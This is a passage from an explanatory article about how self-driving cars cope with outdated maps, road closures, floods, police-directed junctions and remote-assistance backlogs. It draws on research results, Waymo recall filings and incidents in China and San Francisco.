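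With no old map, their camera model scored 39.4. With one, it scored 77.7. Models trained on three kinds of automatically damaged map came close, with 71.5 to 76.7, but they behaved very differently on changed roads. Those trained on random noise made only small shifts, while one trained on scripted edits concentrated on lane markings. Separate scores for a version that also labels each change reveal how little of the high average comes from updating the map:

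| Type of line | Accuracy at detecting that a scene contains such a change | Score for drawing the lines |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | – | 78.5 |
| Changed, all types together | 71.5% | 14.0 |
| Inserted | 68.5% | 7.6 |
| Deleted | 61.0% | 16.3 |
| Reshaped | 68.0% | 4.6 |
| Repainted | 61.0% | 6.3 |

The scores for changed lines are low partly because a line counts only if the model both draws it well and labels it correctly. A well-drawn new lane labelled as unchanged gets no credit. Still, the model is much better at detecting that something has changed than at drawing what is there now. A car could use such a model to warn it that its map is out of date, but it couldn't safely follow the new lanes the model draws.

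The hand-made edits did help with detection. A model trained on scripted edits lost 36.0 points of accuracy when tested on real changes instead of scripted ones, while one trained on the hand-edited maps lost 3.5 points. Much of the drop that Lambert and Hays measured may therefore come from unrealistic training examples, which better data can fix.

### Getting a correction to the whole fleet

*RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), developed mostly by researchers at Alibaba's delivery arm Cainiao, combines change detection, online mapping and the pooling of evidence in one system. Each car sorts the lines into those that still match the map, those that are out of date and those that are new, and estimates how uncertain it is about the position of every point. A cloud service then merges the lines from many drives and gives more weight to the more certain points, much as a Kalman filter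 does when combining position estimates.

Repeated drives improved the map. On straight roads, its score rose from 45.6 on the second pass to 57.6 on the third, while three methods that did not use this shared map averaged 37 to 40. Without the uncertainty estimates, the score on the third pass was only 50.7. The test used 15 short clips, so the exact gains are not very reliable.

Detecting changes from a single pass remained hard. On added and removed crosswalks, RTMap averaged 57.4% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for the 2021 method on the same test. It detected more of the changes (48.9% against 40.0%) but correctly identified slightly fewer unchanged scenes (66.0% against 68.2%). If it judged each tile once, it would raise about 113 false alarms on the 10-kilometre trip. Crosswalks are only one kind of change, but the result suggests that pooling several passes is still necessary.

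Zhang and colleagues pool evidence more simply. Their software divides the campus into half-metre squares and counts how often the golf cart's predicted lines cross each one. It keeps only lines that appear repeatedly, compares them with the stored map in 30-metre cells, and flags cells where the two agree poorly. A person then resolves the conflicts in a map editor. At a junction under construction, the software correctly drew a road narrowed by white barriers, but nearby orange traffic posts muddled another part of the drawing.

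The three-dimensional base layer, which many cars use to work out their position, is harder to repair than the lane lines. In *SceneEdited*, Lin, Chin and colleagues (2025) removed poles, buildings and other objects from stored point clouds and inserted others, making more than 23,000 artificial changes. They then tested whether three existing programs that build 3D shapes from photographs could fill in the missing objects. The median error was about 11 metres, far too large for a map that should place a car within 20 centimetres. A company would probably have to send a car with lidar past the spot instead.

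People still do much of the map repair. *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales* (2024), a blog post by the Nuro team, describes the standard approach, in which cars detect changes on the road and human labellers correct the map later. According to the post, companies found this workable because many map features stay the same for months or years, except near construction sites.

How long a correction takes depends partly on how often the fleet's cars pass the spot. A fleet that needs 21 independent looks at a tile could collect them in half a day on a street its cars pass 50 times a day, but would need a week on a street they pass three times a day. Checking, redrawing and testing the map take more time, and Du and colleagues do not report how long their cloud service takes.

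The response times in the cases described earlier vary widely. At Tesla, a phone call closes an area but doesn't change the lane map. The maps for Cheng and colleagues' trucks are updated daily, while Waymo took about 16 days to correct its maps and software after the Phoenix crash. A road crew can close a lane at midnight and reopen it by five, before a daily update would reach any car.

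## Recognising closed lanes, floods and police directions

A car that reaches a closed lane before it receives a map correction has to work out the closure from what its sensors detect. Detecting every cone is not enough, because the car also has to work out which temporary rule the cones indicate for that stretch of road, and the same dozen cones can indicate several different rules.

| Arrangement | What it usually means |
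|---|---|
| A slanting row that crosses a lane | The lane ends here, so merge |
| A straight row along a lane line | Do not cross; the lane on one side may be closed |
| A row across the mouth of a ramp | The ramp is closed |
| A ring around an open manhole | Steer around it and carry on in the same lane |
| A stack on the back of a truck | Nothing yet |

To choose between these meanings, software has to use the spacing of the cones and nearby cues such as warning signs, an arrow board, a parked truck with flashing lights, workers, and drivers already merging. Any of these may be missing or out of place. Waymo (2023) said it prepares its cars for handheld signs, cones of all colours and sizes, and roadworks without proper signs. Wind and passing lorries move cones, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) points out that a car has to interpret displaced cones, temporary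 barriers and workers' gestures in context.

### Why a row of cones can look like an opening

Closures are harder to recognise on fast roads, because crews spread the cones out. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2023) gives a formula for the taper, the slanting row that closes a lane:

L = W S² / 60 at 40 mph or less

L = W S at 45 mph or more

L is the length of the taper in feet, W is the width of the closed lane in feet, and S is the speed in miles per hour. In the taper, the gap between cones in feet should not exceed the speed limit in miles per hour. Along the closed lane beyond the taper, the gap can be twice as long. For a lane 12 feet wide, this gives the following values.

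| | 30 mph street | 65 mph freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the taper | 55 m | 238 m |
| Gap between cones in the taper | 9 m | 20 m |
| Sideways step from one cone to the next | 61 cm | 30 cm |
| Gap between cones along the closed lane | 18 m | 40 m |
| Time to drive past the taper at the limit | 4.1 s | 8.2 s |

A car about 5 metres long and 2 metres wide fits easily through the 40-metre gap between freeway cones, so a planner that treats the cones as separate obstacles will find a usable opening every 1.4 seconds. The taper is also hard to recognise from close up, because each cone stands only 30 centimetres further into the lane than the one before, and three or four of them look much like a straight row along the lane line. The software has to fit a line through cones spread over 100 metres or more, and lidar points are sparse at that distance.

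Suppose a detector finds each cone 95% of the time and its misses are independent. The chance of finding all 13 cones in the freeway taper is 0.95¹³, or about 51%, so software that needs an unbroken row would fail about half the time. If the detector missed one cone, software that infers the line from the other twelve would lose very little accuracy.

Engineers could make the software quicker to infer a closure, but then it might treat a lane as closed because of a single cone that fell off a truck. A needless stop on a freeway is itself dangerous. The right threshold depends on how often each arrangement occurs and how much harm each mistake does, and nobody has much data on either for unusual arrangements.

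### Rare scenes and confident mistakes

Road closures are rare in the recorded driving that perception and planning software learns from. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 short recordings, about 12 hours in all, chosen from situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. At that rate, 1,000 hours of driving contain less than 18 minutes of such situations, which include construction but also debris, unusual vehicles and sudden cut-ins.

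Training usually aims to reduce a network's average error, which rare scenes barely affect. If these scenes made up 0.03% of the data, a network that went from handling half of them wrongly to handling all of them correctly would lower its average error by 0.015 percentage points. A tiny improvement on empty roads could lower the average more. Engineers therefore search their recordings for rare scenes and show them to the network more often than they occur. This helps with the kinds of closure they thought to search for.

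A network that meets an unfamiliar scene may also give no sign of trouble. Most classifiers compute a raw score z for each possible label and convert the scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network must divide a total probability of one among the labels it was trained to use. Suppose the labels are "open lane" and "closed lane", with scores of 4 and 0. The network then reports an open lane with a probability of 98.2%. If a strange scene doubles both scores, the probability rises to 99.97%, even though nothing about the scene makes an open lane more likely. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that in a very common type of network, built from units called ReLUs, confidence usually approaches 100% as an input moves further from the training data.

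The theorem implies that a high probability from the network is weak evidence that its training data included anything similar. It doesn't imply that all unusual roadworks will produce a confident error, because real camera images are not infinitely far from the training data. Engineers can train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning, or train a separate detector for unfamiliar input. But if the networks are all trained on the same recordings, those recordings may contain no examples of a particular kind of closure.

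### Tests on work zones and rare events

In *ROADWork Dataset*, Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University collected and labelled images and videos of work zones, then tested general-purpose vision models on them. Models designed to find any object from a written description did badly, but further training on the work-zone images raised their average precision by 32.2 points. The retrained models also found new work-zone images in other recordings at 12.8 times the previous rate, which helped with the shortage of examples.

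The gains were large, but most were in finding and describing things. The researchers also had software predict a drivable path through each work zone. With information about the roadworks included, 75.3% of the paths had an angular error below half a degree, 8.1 percentage points more than without it. Half a degree is 44 centimetres at 50 metres and 87 centimetres at 100 metres. About a quarter of the paths were off by at least that much, in places where a lane may be only a metre wider than the car.

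Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, seem well suited to closures because they have learned from written descriptions of the world as well as from driving. A model trained on text about road crews might link a truck, an arrow board and a row of cones to a lane closure without having trained on that exact layout. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such models with 20,498 questions about 19,200 driving images. When they damaged or removed the images, the models often still gave plausible answers, which must have come from general knowledge or the wording of the question. A fluent explanation of why a lane is open is therefore poor evidence that the model based its answer on the image.

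Scores for driving decisions look better. Human raters for *WOD-E2E* scored several possible paths through each scene from 0 to 10, and a model earns a high score if its path stays close to one they rated highly. In *Poutine* (2025), Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues trained a vision-language model on driving, then refined it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The refined model won Waymo's 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99. On a separate set of scenes, a version without the reinforcement learning scored 8.12, close to the score for the recorded expert driving.

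That is a strong result on scenes selected for being difficult. But the model only has to propose a path for the next five seconds, and nothing in the recording reacts to it. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what it sees next. Several failures in Waymo's recall filings developed over a longer time, as a car entered a closed lane and kept driving, or stopped correctly and then moved off. A model could score well on five-second paths and still make those mistakes.

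### Ramp signs and gaps between cones

Four Waymo recalls from 2026 cover failures at closures, floods and junctions where police direct traffic. A recall of this kind is a notice of a safety defect, which the company can usually fix with new software while the cars stay on the road. The table lists the failures by what the car got wrong.

| Recall | What happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
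| 26E035 | Six cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Recognition |
| 26E035 | Seven cars drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, 18 May | Priority, recognition or both |
| 26E026 | One car entered flood water in San Antonio, 20 April | The choice to slow instead of stopping |
| 26E087 | One car moved off against an officer's signal, 8 May | Keeping a command in force |
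| 26E086 | Eleven cars entered closed freeway lanes, 1 October to 9 November | Recognition and avoidance |

The Phoenix cases are the simplest. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars did not recognise the signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. One car did so on 11 April and five on 19 April. Because the construction was planned in advance, an up-to-date entry in the map's live layer could have kept the cars away even if their perception software missed every sign.

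The Bay Area cases are harder to interpret. Seven cars drove between the cones closing off the adjacent lane and into active construction. Waymo said the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. It did not name the other hazards or say how many of the seven cars each cause affected. Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, treats the case mainly as a problem of priorities, which may be right but is more definite than the filing.

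The two causes are difficult to separate because many planners add up the expected penalties of each path. Waymo has not published its planner's penalties, but as an invented example, suppose staying in the lane has a penalty of 10 because a truck ahead is drifting towards the car. Entering a closed lane has a penalty of 20, but the software is only 40% sure that the lane is closed, so it counts the penalty as 0.4 × 20 = 8 and enters the closed lane. Either raising its confidence to 60% or raising the penalty to 30 would bring the expected penalty to 12 and keep the car out. A car can therefore partly recognise a closure and still drive into it, and an engineer might reasonably blame either perception or priorities.

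Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his car sped up where lanes were merging, with construction signs and lights around and police in the distance (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that Slade posted about the ride on 19 May and described the car going through cones and around trucks while police chased it. The date suggests that this was one of the seven cars, though Waymo's filing does not identify any ride. Slade also posted a video that, by SFist's account, showed a remote operator taking over before the trouble began. If so, the software may not have made every decision on that trip.

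A plausible explanation for cars speeding up in construction zones is that closed lanes are often empty. On an ordinary freeway, an empty lane is a good reason to drive at the normal speed, and software that does not recognise the closure will treat the closed lane the same way. Waymo's June update made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which suggests that the earlier software did not do this reliably.

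### Eleven more closed lanes

After that update, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the company's filing 26E086, quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On 6 November Waymo changed its operations to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but on 9 November three more cars entered lanes marked closed by cones. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

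Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the filings, says that cones, patrol vehicles and construction vehicles closed the lanes in the first eight cases. It adds that the software could keep driving at high speed after entering a closed lane. A better cone detector would not help when only a parked patrol car blocks the lane.

California's regulators also described a case with no fixed barrier, a traffic break, in which a police car weaves slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. A Waymo tried to get around a highway patrol car that was doing this, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Software that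 predicts the paths of separate vehicles treats a slowly weaving patrol car as an obstacle to overtake, and the open road ahead makes this mistake more likely. To recognise the signal to stay behind, the software must identify the car as a police car and interpret its pattern of movement.

The June recall covered 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, the ones that could then drive on freeways without a human driver. The November recall covered 4,488 cars with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The two generations carry different sensors, so if both entered closed lanes, as Wilkins reports, the cause is more likely to be the software that interprets the scene than a weakness in one set of cameras or lidars.

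Across the two recalls, 24 cars passed closure signs or entered closed lanes, at least 15 of them on three days (five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November). Cars running the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake at a confusing closure until somebody intervenes, whereas human drivers make different mistakes and most probably get through. An average failure rate doesn't show that the danger to road crews comes in bursts.

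### A flood the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported that the flood swept the car away. The car had at least detected the hazard, so the error lay in how it responded.

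A simple rule for the decision is to stop if

p × D > c

where p is the probability that the water is too deep, D is the harm done by driving into deep water, and c is the harm done by a needless stop. Take D as 1,000. On a quiet street, where a needless stop is a nuisance, c might be 1, and the car should stop if p is above 0.1%. On a faster road another vehicle might hit the stopped car from behind, so c might be 50, and the threshold rises to 5%. A 2% suspicion of deep water would then stop the car on the quiet street but not on the faster road.

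These values are also invented, but they fit the defect, which Waymo said was limited to "higher speed roadways". The company did not explain why its cars slowed but kept going on those roads. Engineers may have set the software to avoid sudden stops in fast traffic, which is sensible in most situations but unsafe when the road ahead is flooded.

Slowing down is often a good compromise. If a pedestrian might step into the road, a slower car has more time to react and will do less harm if it hits someone. But slowing down doesn't protect a car that still drives into deep water. The US National Weather Service warns that about 30 centimetres of fast-moving water can carry away a small car. Slowing down helps only if the car uses the extra time to judge the depth before it reaches the water, and stops if it can't.

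Water depth is hard to measure from a car. Smooth water reflects many laser pulses away from the lidar, and a camera may record little more than a reflection of the sky. A prior map could help because it stores the shape of the dry road. Still water has a level surface, so if the map shows the road falling 50 centimetres from the water's edge to the bottom of a dip, the water there is about 50 centimetres deep. On a 5% slope, misplacing the edge by 2 metres changes the estimate by 10 centimetres. The method would fail if the water were flowing downhill or had washed away part of the road. Waymo has not described using it.

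As a temporary measure, Waymo kept its cars off fast roads at times and in places with a high risk of flooding. This depends on forecasting where water will collect. In May, flash floods in Atlanta caught several Waymos, and one had to be recovered, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

### An officer the car lost sight of

Recall 26E087 followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, citing the filing, reports that the junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not adequately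 keep following a traffic controller's command while the controller was hidden. The company linked no other crash to the fault.

A crash report that Waymo submitted in May probably describes the same event. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces it with the day of the month blacked out. At about ten in the morning in Austin, a Waymo stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, waited for cross traffic to clear and moved off at the same junction into which an officer had directed another car. The two cars collided, with the Waymo travelling at 8 mph. The report lists no injuries, but tow trucks removed both vehicles. It also lists the Waymo as inside its operational design domain, so the system was supposed to handle a junction under police control.

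Tracking software can follow a pedestrian hidden behind a bus by predicting their position. The prediction becomes less certain with time, so it is reasonable for the software to eventually drop the pedestrian. But an officer's signal to stop remains valid while the officer is out of view, however uncertain the officer's position becomes. If software stores the signal only as a property of the tracked officer, it will lose the signal when it drops the officer. Waymo has not said whether its software worked that way.

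A rough calculation shows how long a car should keep obeying an officer's command to stop after losing sight of the officer. Suppose officers hold each stream of traffic for 30 seconds on average, and the chance that they release it in the next second is the same however long it has waited. The probability that the command still applies t seconds after the officer is hidden is then exp(−t / 30), which is 85% after 5 seconds and 72% after 10. A car that treats the command as expired after a few seconds is very likely to be wrong.

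The robotaxi may also have wrongly treated the clear junction as a reason to go. At an ordinary stop, a gap in the cross traffic is a reason to go. When officers control the junction, a gap often means that they have stopped one stream of traffic and are about to release another, which may not be the robotaxi's. In the Austin crash, only the other driver had permission to enter.

The software should not hold the command for ever, because officers finish and leave. It needs conditions for releasing the command, such as a new gesture, a clear view of a junction with no officer in it, or other vehicles in the same lane moving off. The Straits Times reported that Waymo completed an update on 6 November, but did not give the conditions the company chose.

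### What 10,000 construction zones a day can show

In May 2026 Waymo stated that its vehicles safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist and Fox Business. With roughly 3,800 cars in the fleet, that is between two and three zones per car per day, which is believable in large cities. This is good evidence that the cars usually cope with roadworks, despite the cases above. Even a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures a day, which would be hard to hide.

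The figure says much less about freeways, because Waymo did not divide it by type of road. Freeway trips were available in only five of the company's 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, and many trips in those five areas never touch a freeway. The 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn fell within 40 days. If the cars still passed 10,000 zones a day, the failure rate depends heavily on how many of those zones were on freeways:

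| Share of zones on freeways | Freeway zones passed in 40 days | Rate of closed-lane entries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 10% | 40,000 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 1 in 360 |

The top row is impossible, since most of Waymo's driving areas had no freeway service. Waymo hasn't published enough to show which of the other rows is closer to the true rate. That rate could also be higher than in any row, because many construction zones need no decision from the car. A crew working behind cones on the shoulder counts as a construction zone, but a robotaxi can pass it safely without detecting it. A better denominator would be the number of times a crew had closed the lane the car was using or about to enter.

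Waymo also did not define "safely". In another crash report on Platform Aeronaut's site, from San Francisco in May 2026, a Waymo travelling at 2 mph on a narrow street hit a folding sign that marked utility work. A car at 65 mph has about a thousand times as much kinetic energy, so the same mistake on a freeway could kill a worker. Thousands of low-speed passes without a crash cannot rule out that kind of harm.

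### A pit in Chongqing and a barrier in Anhui

On 6 August 2025, a Baidu Apollo Go robotaxi carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, China. Chinese news media reported that local people helped rescue the passenger, who was unhurt. Residents reportedly said that barriers and warning signs surrounded the site. Early reports gave no technical cause, so it is unclear whether the car failed to detect the barriers, misjudged what they enclosed or followed an outdated map.

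A pit is hard to detect directly because there is nothing above the ground to reflect a laser pulse. If a lidar is 2 metres above the road and a pit 3 metres wide begins 20 metres ahead, a pulse that just clears the near edge drops only another 3 × 2 / 20 = 0.3 metres before it reaches the far side. The lidar therefore detects only a gap in the ground points with 30 centimetres of wall behind it, much like a puddle or a patch of dark asphalt. The barriers around a pit are far easier to detect, provided the software treats them as the edge of a closed area and not as a few objects with spaces in between.

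The other Chinese case involved driver assistance. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three people died. Crews had closed the car's side of the road for repairs and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway. By Xiaomi's account, published three days later, the assistance system was driving at 116 km/h when it detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, steering and braking. The car hit the barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, and its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

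At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres a second. Under hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs four seconds and 65 metres to stop, not counting the driver's reaction time. The warning came too late for the driver to stop, so the driver could avoid a crash only by steering through an unfamiliar diversion in the dark. A system that recognised the closure from the signs and the diversion might have warned the driver much earlier than one that reacted only to an obstacle in its path.

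Unlike the passenger in Chongqing, the Xiaomi driver was supposed to supervise the system throughout the trip. Xiaomi's log shows that the system had earlier warned the driver to pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel. The SU7 also had a separate automatic emergency braking function, but Xiaomi stated that on this version of the car it did not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals. Much of the equipment that crews use to close a lane would therefore not have triggered it.

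## Stopping, looking again and asking for help

Several cars in Waymo's recall filings got into trouble because they kept moving. A car with low confidence in its path can instead slow down or stop, collect more sensor data and try again.

Suppose the robotaxi on the midnight street has detected the first few cones, and its software estimates a 30% chance that the lane is closed. The car first slows down to collect more data per metre of road. A lidar that scans ten times a second records a scan every 1.3 metres at 30 mph and every 22 centimetres at 5 mph. If the extra scans don't settle whether the lane is closed, the car stops. While it waits, a worker may step out from behind the truck or another driver may merge left. Either would be further evidence of a closure. The planner then searches for another path, such as one through the next lane.

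If no path passes the software's checks, the car asks remote assistance for help. A Waymo typically goes ahead once it gets advice, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. A car that still can't continue pulls over, or stays where it is until a recovery crew drives or tows it away.

A fault in the car itself can also end the trip. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, ranked faults by how much driving ability the car had left. The table simplifies the ranking in a report Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

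| Degraded state | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Finishes its trip under tighter limits, then returns to base |
| 3 | Pulls over at a safe place beside the road |
| 4 | Slows gradually and stops away from junctions and other high-risk areas |
| 5 | Stops quickly in its lane |

A car in the worst state stops where it is because it can no longer drive to a better place. It may still count as having reached a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the J3016 standard does not require the risk to be minimal, despite the name. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the standard to set a minimum requirement. He says that if a car waiting for remote help pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at Level 3, where the system can hand the driving back to a person.

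### When a stop is worth the risk

The rule for flooded roads applies to any path that might be unsafe. If H is the harm of continuing on an unsafe path and S is the harm of stopping here, the car should stop when the probability that the path is unsafe is above S / H. If H is 100, the threshold is 1% on a quiet street where S is 1, and 20% in a fast lane where S is 20.

Driving on with a 19% chance of danger sounds reckless, and a good planner would look for a third option. If the car can reach the hard shoulder, S might fall from 20 to 3, and the car should pull over whenever the probability of danger is above 3%. But with a low threshold, people who know that the car stops easily can force it to stop on purpose.

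Most stops should be short, because a second look usually settles the question. Suppose the car on the quiet street stops at p = 3%. Its next look has a 90% chance of revealing a danger that is there and a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the look finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

p = (0.03 × 0.1) / (0.03 × 0.1 + 0.97 × 0.9) ≈ 0.3%

and the car can go. This happens about 88% of the time. If the look does find something, p rises to 22%, and the car should stay put and ask for help.

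The calculation assumes that the second look is independent of the first. As with map changes, more frames from the same spot don't provide that independence, so creeping forward a metre or waiting for the traffic to move can help more than taking another hundred frames. The rule also fails if the network confidently misses a closure, because p will then be near zero and the car won't stop at any threshold.

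### Wrong advice in Chandler

A remote helper can also make things worse. In May 2021 a Waymo car carrying a passenger stopped at a junction in Chandler, Arizona, instead of turning onto a street lined with cones. A remote employee then gave the car guidance that Waymo later called "improper", according to KESQ's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*. Waymo did not say what was wrong with the guidance.

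The car made the turn, stopped again and blocked part of a lane. Four minutes later it backed up and blocked more of the lane, so other drivers had to cross a double yellow line to get past. A construction crew took away a cone in its path, but the car didn't move. Then it drove off while a Waymo worker was telling the passenger over the car's speakers that roadside help was coming. It stopped among more cones further on, then drove off again as the recovery driver walked up. The passenger arrived about 20 minutes late and got a refund.

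Nobody was hurt, and Waymo's software has changed a great deal since 2021. But the incident exposed a coordination problem that better perception would not solve. The car was still trying to drive on after the people supporting it had decided to send a driver. Smith told CNN, which first reported the story, that he was surprised nobody had commanded the car to stay put. A simple safeguard would be to keep the car from moving from the moment the company dispatches a crew until the crew has finished.

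### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Far too many self-driving cars needed help at once, unlike in Chandler, where several people were trying to help one car.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but a car sometimes asks remote assistance to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company added these checks out of caution during its early deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the answers came too slowly.

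Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests for help began to rise far above their usual volume. Waymo has not said whether darkness contributed. Some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for an answer, and at about 5.55 p.m. the company suspended its service and began to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

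Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each, totaling at least 53 hours, that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says the count includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and erratic drivers. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest of the cars.

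SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, confuses stops with cars when it says "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled in the same event, since only 829 cars were there. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentage.

Axios reported that outside experts first suspected the power cut had knocked out the mobile network and left the cars unable to reach anyone. Waymo's later filing describes a flood of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. That fits the view of Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a fault in the cars' own software. The cars waited for an answer, as their designers intended, but the company had not planned for hundreds of them to wait at the same time.

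On 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to give the numbers to the commission, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company published the stoppage count three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it still would not disclose how many remote operators it has per car or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

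### How a short queue becomes a long one

A small shortage of staff can cause very long delays. Waymo has not published its request rates, so suppose that cars send 20 requests a minute and the staff can answer 15. The backlog then grows by five a minute, and a new request has to wait for everything ahead of it:

waiting requests = (20 − 15) × t

delay = waiting requests / 15

where t is the number of minutes since the surge began.

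| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | 20 minutes |

After six minutes, every new request leads to a stop long enough to meet the commission's definition of a stoppage. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, which would be more than a third of the Waymos in the affected area. If requests then fall to ten a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog, so an operator that waits until the streets are blocked reacts too late.

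A real queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car sends no further requests, but by then most of the fleet would have stopped. Cars that block each other can also make the queue grow faster. Smith noticed in images from the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car may send its own request, but it can't use the answer until the car in front moves. He suggests freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

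The queue also affects whether a car should wait, so the car needs an estimate of the delay. Suppose each minute at a standstill in a junction adds 1 to the harm of stopping. If the answer comes within a minute, S is 1 and the car should wait whenever p is above 1%. If the answer will take 20 minutes, S is 20 and the threshold is 20%, the same as in the fast lane. A car that estimates the danger of crossing at 3% should ask for help on an ordinary day, but during the outage it should treat the junction as a four-way stop or find a place to park.

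Waymo told the commission that a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can act sooner. It said it can now also mark a region as being in a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In the example, the backlog would stop growing if requests fell by a quarter or if staff capacity rose by a third.

Fewer requests also mean that more cars cross dark junctions without a human check. The effect depends on how often staff used to answer "no", which Waymo has not published. If they often held cars back, some cars will now go when they should have waited. But the checks mostly caused delay if staff confirmed nearly every request, and Waymo then loses little by dropping them.

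### When much of a fleet stops at once

One stopped car is easier to tolerate than many stopped at once. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure".

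In San Francisco, the cars had met a real change in the road. The Wuhan failure had a different cause, but where the cars stopped mattered even more. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars that stopped in the middle lane of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides, instead of pulling over. Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions and suggests that the failure had triggered safety stops. The police said that nobody was injured. That was partly luck, because a passenger who gets out in the middle lane of an expressway is in much more danger than one who gets out at a dark city junction.

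China then suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

A smaller stranding happened on 4 July 2026, when heavy traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge trapped about a dozen Waymos. Some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo's crews cleared some of the cars and tow trucks took others. One Waymo caught fire after driving over fireworks, but SlashGear mentions no injuries.

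Quicker remote answers would not have helped much that night, because there was no open path for a person to suggest. A car with a flat battery also can't drive on once the road clears, so a car that can safely wait ten minutes may become a lasting obstacle after several hours. An operator could avoid some of this by keeping its cars away from a large event before it finishes.

Smaller groups of cars can get stuck too. In March 2026, witnesses in Culver City, near Los Angeles, reported that Waymos turning right at one junction had repeatedly got stuck there over several days. FOX 11, which covered the problem in *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*, could not establish why.

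### Crashes behind stopped and braking cars

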